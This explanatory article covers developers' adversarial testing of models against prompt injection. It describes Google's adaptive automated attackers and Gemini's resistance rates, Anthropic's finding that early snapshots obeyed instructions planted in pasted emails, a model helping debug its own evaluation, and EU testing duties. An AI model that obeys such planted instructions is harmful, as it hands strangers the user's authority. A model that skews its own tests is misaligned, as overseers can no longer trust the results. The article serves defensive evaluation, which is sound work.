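Google also attacks its models continuously. The 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that run against past, current and future versions of Gemini. For Workspace, its suite of office software, Google adds human red teams and a catalogue of new attacks from internal and external programmes.

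Google's 2026 system goes further, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. To keep its automated attacker from reusing whatever worked before, Google rewards it for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, but not for new wording alone. PIPETTE-Red follows the same principle. Google hasn't published a list of its system's techniques or a measure of how many it covers, so outsiders can't tell whether its attacks are more varied than GPT-Red's.

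The same report describes the test mentioned earlier, in which an attacker restricted to one technique did better than an unrestricted one. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the unrestricted attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in only 36%.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, citing measurements by Gray Swan. The claim may well be true despite the figures above, since a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still fail in most scenarios against an attacker who uses the right technique. A team choosing a model needs to know how often it fails against such attackers as well as how much it has improved.

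### Anthropic's unexpected side effect

Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. The finding comes from the model's system card, or safety report, which Damianakis and Psounis cite.

The model may have learned to distrust tool results but not user messages. A pasted email arrives inside the user's message, so the model may give a stranger's words the user's authority. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting this problem, so its account is credible evidence that a repair can have this effect. However, Anthropic observed the problem in unfinished versions and gave no rates, so the account is not evidence that the released model has the weakness.

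The shop faces the same risk whenever its supplier updates the model. Staff sometimes paste a customer's complaint into the chat instead of asking the assistant to open the inbox. If a regression suite delivers every attack through the mail tool, it won't detect whether the assistant has become worse at handling pasted text. For its most serious findings, the shop should deliver the same email both through the mail tool and as pasted text, and record the two success rates separately.

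Anthropic's results for finished models look much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent observation, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software. On the broader Gray Swan benchmark, some attacks on Opus 5 still worked, so "solved" is too strong even for this model.

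It is also unclear how independent the testing was. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A model that helps repair its own tests could introduce errors in its favour, even unintentionally, and an outside evaluator with separate tools would be better placed to notice them. This doesn't show that any published figure is wrong.

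VentureBeat also connects the system card's figures with an attack on a live product. The injection weakness that Anthropic documented for Opus 4.6 had appeared in production two weeks before that model's release. Anthropic's disclosure therefore described a practical problem, although one case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed against real users.

### What a company that rents a model can use

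Developers' figures apply to the configuration they tested, which may not be the one a customer receives. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic notes that hidden safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The model did less well through the programming interface without such instructions. A company that builds on that interface has to write and test its own safety instructions.

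A model's name can also cover more than one version. When OpenAI released the revised GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August, the July version remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI ran the safety tests on the August version at the lowest reasoning setting, whereas Wallace's team used roughly the high setting. The shop should therefore compare its results with a published score only if the version and the reasoning setting both match.

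The most important missing figure for the shop is how often a repaired weakness returns. Developers mostly report each model's success rate on a set of attacks, which doesn't show whether new failures are old ones that have returned.

A useful report from a company that deploys an application would track each finding, giving the date of each repair, later changes to the model and tools, and the result of every retest. The company could then compare the share of repaired findings that worked again after a model upgrade with the share that did so after a prompt edit. The shop can start collecting this information immediately, because its regression suite already stores most of it.

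Companies that buy an application would learn more from the same records than from a supplier's claim that it does regular red teaming. A buyer could ask when the supplier last tested the current version, whether the attacker in that test could adapt, and how many old findings remain open. A supplier may reasonably withhold the attack text until the flaw is fixed, but the dates and results reveal much less to an attacker.

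### Who has a legal duty to test

The EU AI Act's explicit duty of adversarial testing applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate any model with "systemic risk", and to conduct and document adversarial tests that help identify and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty has applied since August 2025.

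Separate rules cover high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Once those rules apply, providers will have to test a system before they put it on the market and make it resistant to attacks that exploit its weaknesses. Adversarial testing is a sensible way to check this resistance, but the Act doesn't require prompt fuzzing or purple-team drills, or set a schedule for them. Companies that only use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and monitor its operation, but they have no general duty to test it adversarially.

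The shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and renting a powerful model doesn't make the shop responsible for the tests required of that model's provider. The AI Act would therefore not require the shop to run adversarial tests.

Data-protection law is more relevant to an assistant that reads order histories. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk. Where appropriate, this includes regularly testing whether their security measures work. The regulation doesn't mention language models, but dated results from regression runs and drills would help the shop show that it has a process for such testing.
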